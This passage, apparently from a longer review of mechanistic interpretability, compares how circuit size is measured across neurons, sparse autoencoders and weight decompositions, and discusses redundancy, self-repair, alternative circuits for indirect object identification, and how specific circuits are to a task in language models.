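In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, RelP picked out 257 neurons with high scores on this question. The researchers chose 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". These matched the groups the Anthropic team had found. For five of the six groups, multiplying the group's activations by a constant could change the model's first choice. Suppressing the two Texas neurons, for example, made the model name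 the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

The experiment shows that small groups of neurons can control separate steps of an answer. It doesn't show that the 23 neurons are sufficient, because the rest of the model was still running when the researchers changed those neurons. The researchers had also excluded 12 neurons by hand before the analysis. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They think researchers need principled ways to group neurons and better automatic descriptions of what neurons and groups do.

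### How both results can be true

The finding of a 200-neuron circuit in an 8-billion-parameter model does not contradict the finding that dense models have much larger circuits than sparse ones, because the two teams measured different things.

| | Arora and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units removed | MLP neurons only | MLP neurons, attention channels, residual reads and writes |
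| Same unit at two token positions | Two nodes | One node |
| Dense model | Llama 3.1 8B | Small transformers, mostly with 8 layers |
| Tasks | Agreement in English sentences | Twenty choices in Python |
| Selection | Attribution with RelP | Learned mask |
| Size reported | Nodes | Edges |
| Standard for "small" | SAE circuits and other units in the same model | Circuits in a sparse model with equal loss |

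The choice of units probably matters most. In the Llama experiment, the attention heads stay in place and each surviving neuron can use the whole residual stream. Each neuron in this model has three sets of 4,096 weights (two for reading and one for writing), so 200 neurons have about 2.5 million nonzero weights. All of these would count as edges under the Python experiment's method if every stream coordinate were kept, and that total covers only the MLPs. A pruning search could remove many of the coordinates, but if the information isn't aligned with individual coordinates, the search would have to keep a large share of them.

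Arora and colleagues' results on connections support this reading. They started from the top 1,000 neurons, which had up to 500,000 possible links per example, and ranked the links by RelP. They needed about 100,000 of these links to keep more than 80% of the performance. Each link is the direct influence of one neuron on another, excluding effects that pass through the MLPs in between. The result shows that a circuit with few neurons can be densely connected, although these links are not the same as nonzero weights.

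Other differences also affect circuit size. Counting a neuron separately at each position can only increase the number of nodes in a given circuit. But it also lets the search keep a neuron where it helps and remove it where it does harm, which the Python experiment doesn't allow. The selection method can't explain why the Llama circuits look small, because Gao and colleagues found that learned masks give smaller circuits than attribution, though they did not compare their masks with RelP. The effects of model size and task are harder to guess. A larger model may have enough neurons for common grammatical features to have their own, or agreement may be an easy case.

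Neither team reports a comparison of dense and sparse models in which only MLP neurons are removed and attention stays intact. If the gap between the two kinds of model nearly vanished in that comparison, attention channels and stream coordinates would account for most of it. Applying the learned mask to Llama's neurons, or RelP to the dense Python models, would help separate the effect of the model from that of the search method. Rotating a dense model's stream and heads before pruning would show how much the choice of coordinates contributes. Until someone runs these experiments, both results can stand: a dense model can do a simple grammatical task with a few hundred MLP neurons, and its circuits can still be far larger than a sparse model's when one counts every connection.

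### Learned features as units

Instead of looking for the right native coordinates, an analyst can learn new ones. A sparse autoencoder writes an activation vector x as

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + ε

where each dᵢ is a learned direction, fᵢ is the activation of that feature, and ε is the error term. (The sum usually also includes a constant vector.) Rotating the residual stream rotates x, the directions and ε together but doesn't change the values fᵢ, provided one rotates the autoencoder's input weights too. The number of features in a circuit therefore doesn't depend on the stream's arbitrary coordinates.

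Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced circuits made of such features in 2024, and the agreement sentences in the Llama experiment come from their benchmark. Estimates of these circuits' size vary. Gao and colleagues write that Marks's method needs thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a model's behavior. In the Llama experiment, SAE circuits were about as small as the neuron circuits, but Arora and colleagues tested one type of activation at a time, so each circuit had to account for only part of the model.

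The error term ε complicates any such count. The usual evaluation, which Arora and colleagues followed, lets a circuit include the error as one more node if its attribution is high enough. In Llama's residual stream, that one node is a vector of 4,096 numbers that nobody has explained. A circuit with 50 features and one error node would count as small even if much of its computation happened in the error. The features also depend on the autoencoder's training. A concept may appear as one feature in one autoencoder and as several narrower ones in another, which researchers call feature splitting. In the Gemma tests, however, increasing the number of features from about 16,000 to 65,000 barely changed the size of the circuits.

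A transcoder uses features similar to an SAE's, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs activations at one place in the model. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later layers. The Anthropic team used this method to trace the Dallas question and many other prompts in production models. The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so the resulting graphs also need error terms to match the model's activations.

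Gao and colleagues point out that these graphs also don't fully explain why an attention head attends where it does, and that the average connections between features are so noisy that the analyst has to trace each prompt separately to get a clean circuit. Arora and colleagues object that the Anthropic team never ran its gradient-based tracing with ordinary MLP neurons in place of the transcoder features, so nobody knows how much the learned features improved on the neurons. The neuron circuit for the Dallas question suggests the improvement may be small in at least some cases.

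### Splitting up the weights

A third approach divides the weights instead of the activations. In Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a team led by the company Goodfire applied it to a full language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece reads the input along one direction, vᵢ, and writes along another, uᵢ. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can represent overlapping features. Δ is whatever remains, so the pieces and Δ add up exactly to the original weights. Training keeps Δ small. Rotating the stream's coordinates changes the directions vᵢ and uᵢ but not the number of pieces. An analyst can edit the model by changing the pieces, and researchers did this to alter how the model predicts emoticons.

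A second network estimates which pieces the model needs at each token. It is trained to mark as few pieces as possible as needed, while keeping the output almost unchanged when the others are removed. Bushnaq and colleagues require this to hold for any combination of the unneeded pieces, removed fully or partly, and during training they search for the combinations that change the output most. This is stricter than an ordinary sufficiency test, which removes everything outside the circuit at once. For example, if two pieces add 5 and −5 to the same direction, removing both has no effect, so both would count as unnecessary under the ordinary test, but removing only one would change the output.

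They report that their pieces give a better trade-off than transcoders between the number of active units and reconstruction accuracy, with less feature splitting. In the attention layers, they found pieces with clear functions that spanned several heads. An analysis that treats whole heads as units would have divided these pieces. However, they choose which pieces to keep separately for each token, so a small number of active pieces on each token doesn't imply a small circuit for a whole task. They also note that calling the pieces the network's true mechanisms assumes that networks of realistic size have such mechanisms.

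Yan and colleagues compared Goodfire's method with their own, which approximates a weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones. When they replaced single matrices, Goodfire's original training objective didn't preserve the model's predictions well enough for a fair comparison of circuits, so they used a variant trained to reproduce the matrix's outputs. At equal loss, their method typically needed fewer edges to reach the same sufficiency or necessity, on models from GPT-2 small to Qwen3.5-27B. But each edge they count is a link to one of the model's existing coordinates. Rotating the residual stream would make the sparse matrices dense, so their edge counts depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, unlike the number of Goodfire's pieces.

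### Maps that fit any algorithm

A small circuit can become too easy to find if an analyst may choose new coordinates freely. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The analyst first trains an invertible function, called an alignment map, that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. One or more of these should hold a variable of the algorithm, such as which name occurred twice in an IOI sentence. The analyst then copies the values of those coordinates from a run on one input into a run on another, maps everything back to activations, and checks whether the output matches the algorithm's prediction. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

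Most studies allow only linear maps, and often only rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a limit, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations and that the layer's activations can produce every possible output. An extremely flexible map can then carry out the algorithm itself, like a lookup table. It recognizes the input from its activations and assigns it the value that the algorithm would compute. When values are swapped between inputs, it sends each new combination to some activation that yields the required answer.

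On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, nonlinear maps matched the algorithm to untrained language models, with random weights, at 100% accuracy. They also matched it to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task even after training. Finding a one-coordinate "circuit" under such a map therefore doesn't show where a capability lies, or even whether the model has it.

One answer is to keep the restriction to linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. The known examples of nonlinear representation come from small networks trained on artificial tasks, such as recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols. On this view, linearity is a reasonable assumption about how language models store information. Sutter and colleagues'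 experiments also give some reason to consider the map's complexity, since the map needed for perfect accuracy on IOI became simpler during training. A result could then count as evidence if a much simpler map works on the trained model than on a random model.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, showed that linear maps are not safe either. It starts from a model that makes verbs agree with the number of the subject, and adds one neuron that encodes the subject's gender but has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything. Suppose the neuron's value is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the value along the direction that controls the verb is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The two values are then (−3, −1) for "The man" and (3, −1) for "The woman".

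Swapping the coordinate along the diagonal between these two directions adds 3 to both values of "The man", which gives (0, 2). The second value is now positive, so the model continues with "are". The test wrongly suggests that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the number of the verb. In real models, the researchers trained linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations and found such parasite features in both subject-verb agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that high accuracy under these interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a correct account. In an earlier dispute over a similar illusion, one group replied that an intervention isn't wrong merely because it uses directions the model normally ignores. That reply has less force here, because the diagonal joins two unrelated concepts.

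These objections are stronger for some units than for others. MLP neurons involve no fitting, although choosing 200 of them does. SAEs and parameter decomposition learn their coordinates by reconstructing the model's activations, weights or outputs on general text, so they are less likely to create a variable just for one task. A direction fitted to a particular task is the least constrained. Choosing one in Llama's residual stream means setting 4,095 independent numbers, often with only a few hundred examples. Testing on new sentences of the same kind can reveal overfitting, but it wouldn't reveal the problem with the gender neuron, because the swap would change the verb in those sentences too.

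## Several different circuits for one task

A search can return different circuits for the same task even after researchers have fixed the units, the ablation rule and the tolerance, because more than one circuit in the network can perform the task. This redundancy is a reason why a capability may have no single place in a network, and it is separate from the spreading of features over many neurons, which makes each circuit larger.

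### Copies, backups and alternatives

Redundancy takes several forms, and each distorts ablation tests differently. A network may have working copies, which are parts that compute the same thing at the same time and add their results. It may have a backup that does little until another part is missing. Or it may have alternative subnetworks that can each do the task alone, whether or not they do it in the same way. The table gives invented logit differences for a network with two parts, A and B.

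| Arrangement | Intact | Only A kept | Only B kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are working copies | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B is a backup for A | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| A and B are alternatives | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When two copies of a circuit both contribute to the output, how important each one looks depends on the metric. Each copy alone preserves half the logit difference, so by that metric each is credited with half the effect. Accuracy only requires the right answer to rank above the wrong one, and either copy can do that alone, so by accuracy each copy looks sufficient but not necessary.

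When B is a backup for A, a necessity test underestimates A. A supplies the full score of 4 in the intact network, but ablating it lowers the score by only 1 because B then supplies 3. A sufficiency test overestimates B, which scores 3 alone but contributes nothing in the intact network. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are an example.

When either of two circuits can perform the task alone, a sufficiency test correctly shows that each is sufficient, but a researcher who stops after finding one may take it for the only circuit. A necessity test identifies neither, because the network can still perform the task when only one is removed, as in the earlier example where either half was enough.

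### Self-repair after damage

Backups also exist in other models besides GPT-2 small. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) looked for them in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated the attention or MLP output of one layer at a time.

The paper compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how much ablating the layer lowers that logit once all later layers have responded. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because damage to one layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

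Two responses in later layers explain the difference. In some examples, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token, also lowered it less when the attention layer that had raised it was ablated. These responses were strongest when a middle layer was ablated, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly adds 2.0 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.6.

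Only the attention layers' response to ablation resembles a backup taking over. The MLPs had been lowering the logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less. By layer 23 of 32, the MLPs accounted for almost all of the response. Robustness to ablation is therefore not always evidence of a second circuit.

The researchers who found the IOI circuit suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. The Chinchilla model shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes damages parts of a network by accident, which would reward robustness, but they did not test this.

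Later layers can also counteract earlier ones when nothing is damaged. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured the cosine similarity between what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. It averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, so each layer partly reverses the previous one. The reversal grows with the size of the previous layer's contribution. Suppose a layer adds 10 in some direction and the next layer removes 3. Ablating the first layer also prevents this removal, so the stream loses 7 instead of 10. An analyst who expected a loss of 10 might attribute the difference of 3 to a backup that doesn't exist. GPT-2 shows no such pattern between adjacent layers, so this effect can't explain its backup heads.

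### Networks small enough to search completely

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual standards of interpretability research single out one explanation, a property they call identifiability. They used networks so small that they could test every possible circuit.

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit as a separate network, leaving out all other neurons and connections, and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that together compute XOR. They found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit.

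In the reverse approach, Méloux and colleagues started with two different algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched their intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so a perfect score didn't show which algorithm the network used or where it was implemented.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. These are undercounts, because the researchers left out circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

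However, the 85 perfect circuits may not all be different mechanisms, because some may differ only in harmless connections. A circuit didn't have to be minimal to count, so adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. Six optional connections of this kind turn one circuit into 2⁶ = 64. The different interpretations of a single circuit are harder to dismiss, since they differ on what the same neurons compute.

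Language models also differ from these networks in that they perform many tasks. When a network was trained to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, then leveled off. A network with less spare capacity for each task may have fewer alternative explanations. But scale alone doesn't seem to remove them. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

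### Two circuits for indirect object identification

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (ICML 2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in pretrained language models. Their graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges between attention heads, MLP blocks, the input and the output. They learned a mask over these edges by gradient descent and set the signal along every edge the mask deleted to zero.

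After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The search minimizes

task loss + λₛ × size + λ꜀ × completeness loss + λₒ × overlap

where the completeness loss rewards a circuit if the model fails without it. Each edge e has an adjustable number lₑ, and sigmoid(lₑ) measures how strongly the search favors keeping the edge. The overlap term adds up sigmoid(lₑ) over the edges of the earlier circuit and divides by the total number of edges. An old edge can therefore stay in the new circuit, but only if it is useful enough to outweigh the penalty.

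For IOI, this produced one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test sentence. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of their 2,351 combined edges. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other datasets, mostly about grammar, pairs of circuits shared between 5.1% and 11.0% of their combined edges, with accuracies from 91% to 100%.

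Despite the 4.1% figure, the two IOI circuits mostly connect the same components differently. They contain 68% and 73% of the graph's nodes, and of the nodes in at least one circuit, 64% are in both. Without the overlap penalty, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that shared 18.5% of their edges, far more than chance, so the ordinary search tends to select certain edges.

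In the completeness test, deleting the first circuit from the full model cut accuracy to 46%, about what guessing would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. If the circuits were true alternatives, the second should still have performed the task. Either the 96 shared edges were essential to both, or some of the other 30,000 edges interfered with the second circuit.

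### Eleven shared edges, and then three

A longer series of searches suggests that shared edges matter a lot. Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times on IOI with the overlap penalty. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 edges, but only 11 edges were in all 20 circuits. The researchers, however, take this as evidence against a common core.

But the number of edges common to all runs has to fall as more runs are added. If each search kept a useful edge 80% of the time, only about 1% of such edges would survive 20 searches. Random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. Although the circuits found by the searches differed in hundreds of edges, intersecting circuits from separate runs produced an 11-edge circuit that did the task with over 90% accuracy.

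Starting from these 11 edges, the researchers found a circuit of three that was right 86.7% of the time. The edges form a chain:

1. The token embeddings go to the first MLP.
2. That MLP's output goes to the value input of head 7 in layer 10 (counting layers and heads from zero).
3. The head's output goes to the logits.

The wiring suggests that the circuit simply compares how often the names occur. The head's query and key inputs receive no signal, so it should attend about equally to every token. In the original IOI study, this head is a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. "John" occurs twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so the head should lower the logit of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. If this is right, the circuit uses none of the steps that the original study traced through 26 heads.

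Deleting any one of this chain's edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so the model can do the task without the chain. Deleting any two cut accuracy to about 31%, which means the model usually ranked the wrong name above the right one. Cutting one edge already stops the signal along the chain, so deleting a second would have no further effect if the edges mattered only as links in it. They must also matter in other ways, for example by changing what the first MLP or the head sends elsewhere.

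The circuits found earlier also depended on the chain. Deleting the chain's three edges reduced these circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%. When the researchers banned all three edges from the start, the search found no circuit above 80% accuracy. The search succeeded only after they split IOI by the order of the names, with one set of sentences beginning "Mary and John" and the other "John and Mary", both followed by "John gave a drink to". Each set had circuits that worked well without the chain, using under 3.5% of the edges.

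However, splitting the task also makes it easier. In the first set the answer is always the name that comes first, and in the second set the name that comes second, so a circuit can pick the answer by position without detecting which name occurs twice. The experiment therefore shows that no single edge is necessary for IOI, but not that the model can do the whole task without the chain.

### A counting argument and its premises

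Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. A model has far more subsets of edges than distinguishable outputs, so some very different subsets should produce almost the same output. They attribute this to superposition, but their proof uses only the fact that many contributions add up and does not assume more features than neurons.

The proof sorts all circuits with s edges into boxes according to their effects on the logits. It guarantees a pair with similar effects and low overlap if

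(number of circuits with s edges) / K > 1 + V

K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

where K is the largest possible number of boxes and V is the number of circuits that overlap too much with a given one. B is the largest effect of any edge on a logit, δ is the width of a box, and D is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of logits per prompt.

This condition is hard to satisfy because K grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The proof counts one edge for each head and MLP, or 12 × 13 = 156 in GPT-2 small, so there are at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. With 100 prompts and two logits for each, D is 200. Each logit has at least two possible intervals, so K is at least 2²⁰⁰ and the guarantee fails. The graph used in the experiments has many more edges, but by a rough calculation, requiring an overlap as low as 4.1% still limits the guarantee to about twenty prompts at best. (Low-overlap circuits could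 still exist, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.)

The premises raise further problems:

- The effects of edges must add up, with only a small error. This is plausible for small changes, but these circuits delete about 97% of the edges. Self-repair is a direct counterexample, because one layer's contribution changes when another is missing.
- Every circuit under consideration must already have logits close to the full model's. Two circuits in the same box resemble each other, but both could be wrong. The proof rules this out by assumption, so it doesn't explain why small accurate circuits exist in the first place.
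- The full model must prefer its answer by a clear margin on every prompt. This is the most reasonable premise for IOI, at least after one removes the sentences that the model gets wrong.

The theorem therefore makes multiple circuits plausible without showing that a language model must have them. The case for alternatives rests on the experiments.

### Different circuits with interchangeable parts

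*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) also found that repeated searches give different circuits, but it then tested whether the differences matter. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a random sequence. If the sequence contains "A B C D" and, after some unrelated tokens, ends with "A B C", the model should continue with "D". The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

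In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of their combined edges, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. This small gap was statistically reliable, but most of the variation between circuits also appeared between searches within a single band. The gap therefore does not by itself show that the model copies rare and common tokens by different means.

To test the band-specific edges, the researchers added the edges found in only one condition to those found in all five. The added edges helped almost as much with tokens from other bands as with tokens from their own, which suggests that they were not specialized. The average gain on other bands ranged from 81% of the gain on their own band in the smallest model to 97% in the largest. Without the shared edges, the band-specific edges had an accuracy of zero.

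Edges shared by most of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four larger models, but edges shared by all five conditions recovered as little as 14%. Requiring an edge to appear in every condition therefore discarded much of the common mechanism, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the 11 edges common to 20 IOI circuits.

The researchers also swapped internal activations between bands and found them interchangeable. To check the method, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. The same tests detected the difference in the six models where direct ablation confirmed that the rules used different components. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement produced results consistent with those for copying.

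The circuits did not always transfer fully. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer tokens were 92% accurate on more common ones, but circuits found on more common tokens were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer tokens were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for more common ones. The study also can't rule out differences between token positions or between features inside a component, because its edges connect whole heads and MLPs.

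### Removing a circuit and searching again

Punzo and colleagues tested for alternative circuits more directly in their animacy study (July 2026). In each of four models, they deleted the whole circuit they had found and searched what remained again. The original circuits had faithfulness scores of at least 0.85, but no replacement scored above 0.0005. When they deleted only the 20 top-ranked edges, the best replacements scored between 0.02 and 0.06.

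Other sets of 20 edges were far less important. In Qwen 3 4B, ablating the top 20 cut faithfulness to 0.015, while ablating the most damaging alternative set left it at 0.58. Searches on three different samples of sentences gave circuits that shared 80% to 100% of their edges. Some of this overlap is expected, because the attribution method uses no random mask and all the sentences followed one template.

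The second search adds little to the original ablation. With the top 20 edges removed, the entire remaining network scored between 0.01 and 0.06. A subset of that network could do well only if the other remaining edges were lowering the score, and a method that ranks edges by their individual effects is poorly suited to finding such a subset. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a different objective, or a much larger set of edges, might reveal a backup circuit.

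Different circuits may also share a bottleneck at the connection from the input to the first MLP. This connection was among the highest-ranked edges in the animacy circuits and is the first link in the three-edge IOI chain. If every route needs the first MLP to process the words, deleting the connection disables all of them. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The search that penalized overlap could still keep a few valuable edges, and it found many circuits. Banning the most important edges left no good circuit for animacy, and none for IOI as a whole.

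### Many mechanisms or many samples

Circuits with almost no edges in common can come from a single spread-out mechanism. Suppose 1,000 edges contribute equally to a logit difference of 4, as the neurons did in the earlier example. Any 100 of them give a difference of 0.4, which is enough to rank the right name first. One could therefore divide the edges into ten circuits that share no edges and each have perfect accuracy, even though all ten are samples of the same mechanism.

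Under a stricter standard that requires each circuit to preserve 85% of the logit difference, any two circuits must share at least 700 of their 850 edges.

Chen and colleagues found a similar effect with Edge Pruning, another mask-learning method. The least similar pair of IOI circuits shared 6.4% of their edges when circuits only had to give the right answer, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Some of the variety among IOI circuits therefore comes from testing only for the right answer.

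Current evidence suggests that the different circuits are samples of one mechanism rather than separate mechanisms, at least for copying, where activations were interchangeable and most edges helped in every condition. The question is more open for IOI. The two circuits with 4.1% overlap differ in their edges and in how those edges are spread across layers, but neither difference shows that they compute the answer differently. Both circuits work in isolation, but this doesn't show that the intact model uses both.

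Testing the circuits on altered sentences could help to settle this. If a circuit relies on counting names, as the three-edge chain appears to, an extra mention of "Mary" at the start of the text should remove its preference for "Mary". A circuit that tracks which name is the subject should be less affected. If two circuits fail on the same altered sentences, they are probably samples of one mechanism. Failures on different sentences would be better evidence that the model has more than one way to do the task.

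## Whether a task is a single computation

The sentences in an indirect object identification (IOI) dataset count as one task because researchers wrote them to follow one pattern. A model may still use different neurons for different sentences, so the task may have no small circuit even if each sentence has one.

Suppose each addition problem needs 50 neurons. Five of them matter for every problem, and the other 45 come from a pool of 900 and depend on the digits, so each neuron in the pool matters for one problem in 20. A circuit that works for all problems has to include all 905 neurons. If an analyst keeps only the neurons that matter for at least half of the problems, five remain, and they can't solve any problem on their own. If each problem instead used 45 neurons that no other problem used, a circuit for 1,000 problems would need 45,005 neurons.

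Published circuit sizes mix these two levels. Each 12-neuron circuit from the children's-story model covers one prompt, while the 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement cover many sentences, all of one grammatical type.

### Reuse and specificity

Li and Subramani measured how much circuits vary within a task and between tasks. They used five dense models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard sets of science exam questions in ARC.

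For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the units by attribution and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of the example circuits. They then defined

reuse = average share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit

specificity gap = (accuracy lost on a task by ablating its own circuit) − (average accuracy lost on it by ablating another task's circuit)

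In the addition example, reuse would be 5/50, or 10%. If ablating the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating the other five tasks' circuits lowered it by 58 points on average, the specificity gap would be 2 points.

| Units | Attribution method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
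| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks are much the same across examples and across tasks. Circuits of neurons differ between tasks and even between examples of the same task. Mean ablation gave the same pattern as zero ablation.

Few neurons are reused across examples, but more than chance would produce. If attribution picked a random 10% of the neurons for each example, almost no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 circuits. The 10% cut also hides some consistency among the most important neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, it gives each example a circuit of about 24,000 neurons, many of which presumably hardly matter. For addition, 851 neurons appear in at least half of these circuits, less than 4% of the size of one circuit. A 1% cut gives circuits of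 about 2,400 neurons, and 348 neurons appear in at least half of them, about 15% of the size of one circuit. On the harder science questions, reuse stays below 2% at either cut.

### Shared templates and different answers

The IOI neuron circuit did not fit the pattern. Ablating it left accuracy on IOI unchanged, so the neurons that recur across IOI sentences are not the ones that determine which name the model predicts.

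Another experiment, with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, suggests why. At least half of the IOI sentences had 256 features in common, and ablating them all left accuracy at 100%. But ablating the top 10% of features for each sentence separately lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making the name more than 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between sentences.

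Low reuse of neurons or features can occur even when the model applies a single algorithm to different values. For example, a sentence that ends in "Mary" and one that ends in "Tom" may need different features even if the model follows the same steps in both. The experiments on copying in Pythia models, which swapped internal activations between groups of inputs, are better suited to testing for a single algorithm because they check whether two parts do the same job, even if the parts are different.

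The choice between neurons and features matters most for addition. In Gemma 2 2B, reuse was 4% for neurons and 41% for features. The two numbers aren't fully comparable, since the 10% cut for features applies only to features whose activation differs between the original and the altered problem. Still, the gap suggests that some of the variation between addition problems comes from describing the model in terms of neurons. On the other five tasks, features were at most slightly more consistent than neurons.

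### Two methods, two circuits

Changing the attribution method also changed the circuit, and by more than changing the task did. For the same task and model, the circuits of heads and blocks found with integrated gradients and with RelP had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical circuits and 0 means no unit in common. The circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56 when both were found with integrated gradients. The contrast between neurons and larger units held under both methods, so it is more credible than any particular list of components.

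Li and Subramani also measured reuse during the training of OLMo-2-1B, whose developers published intermediate versions. Here they used heads and blocks, and applied a stricter rule that a unit must appear in 95% of the example circuits. Reuse was between 44% and 67% during the first 32 billion training tokens, then declined, mostly between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens. On IOI it later stayed between 19% and 26% until the final phase of training, and it was lower on the other tasks.

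This is weak evidence that a single general mechanism breaks up into several specialized ones during training. The model performed near chance on addition, the science questions and the color questions for most of this period, so its early circuits on those tasks were not circuits for an ability. The evidence from IOI is better, because ablating the largest IOI circuits did much more harm than ablating random components throughout the main phase. But it shows a decline on only one task.

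### Five attention heads and mathematics

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that disabling about five attention heads badly damages a model's mathematical ability but leaves its general abilities nearly intact. This seems to contradict the low specificity of heads and blocks.

They studied six instruction-tuned models, three from the Llama 3 family and three from Qwen 2.5, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Testing heads one at a time is slow, since choosing five of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B step by step takes 5,120 evaluations. They instead disabled random groups of heads and recorded the accuracy yᵢ in each run i. Then they fitted

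yᵢ = β₀ + (sum of xⱼ over the heads j disabled in run i) + error

where β₀ is the baseline accuracy and xⱼ is the estimated effect of disabling head j. The fit includes a penalty that pushes most of the xⱼ to zero, on the assumption that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, 100 runs were enough, each on 100 word problems from a benchmark called GSM8K with about 20 heads disabled.

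Disabling the five heads with the most negative estimates lowered accuracy on all of GSM8K from 78.5% to 37.8%. It also lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic from 85.3% to 25.1%, although the search had used only word problems. The average over four general benchmarks fell by 1.0 point. Across the six models, the loss on GSM8K ranged from 23 to 61 points.

Two controls support the finding. Ablating five random heads lowered GSM8K scores by 6 points on average, and replacing the chosen heads' outputs with their means lowered scores by 36 points, close to the 41-point drop from setting the outputs to zero. Two of the chosen heads account for most of the drop. Bair and colleagues point out that Yaniv Nikankin and others had already found these two in a study of arithmetic, where one tends to attend to the first number in an expression and the other to the second.

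The results show that a model needs the five heads for normal performance, not that they contain its mathematical ability. Llama 3.1 8B still solved more than a third of the word problems without them. In preliminary experiments, keeping only the task's heads and disabling most of the others gave poor performance, so the heads are far from sufficient. A model that fails to read the operands of a calculation will give wrong answers even if the rest of its mathematics is intact. The heads resemble the transistors in the simulated microprocessor, where losing a basic operation stopped a game that also depended on much else.

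The list of heads is also unstable. With 100 runs, only about a third of the top five heads matched those found by testing heads one at a time, probably because the heads after the first two matter little.

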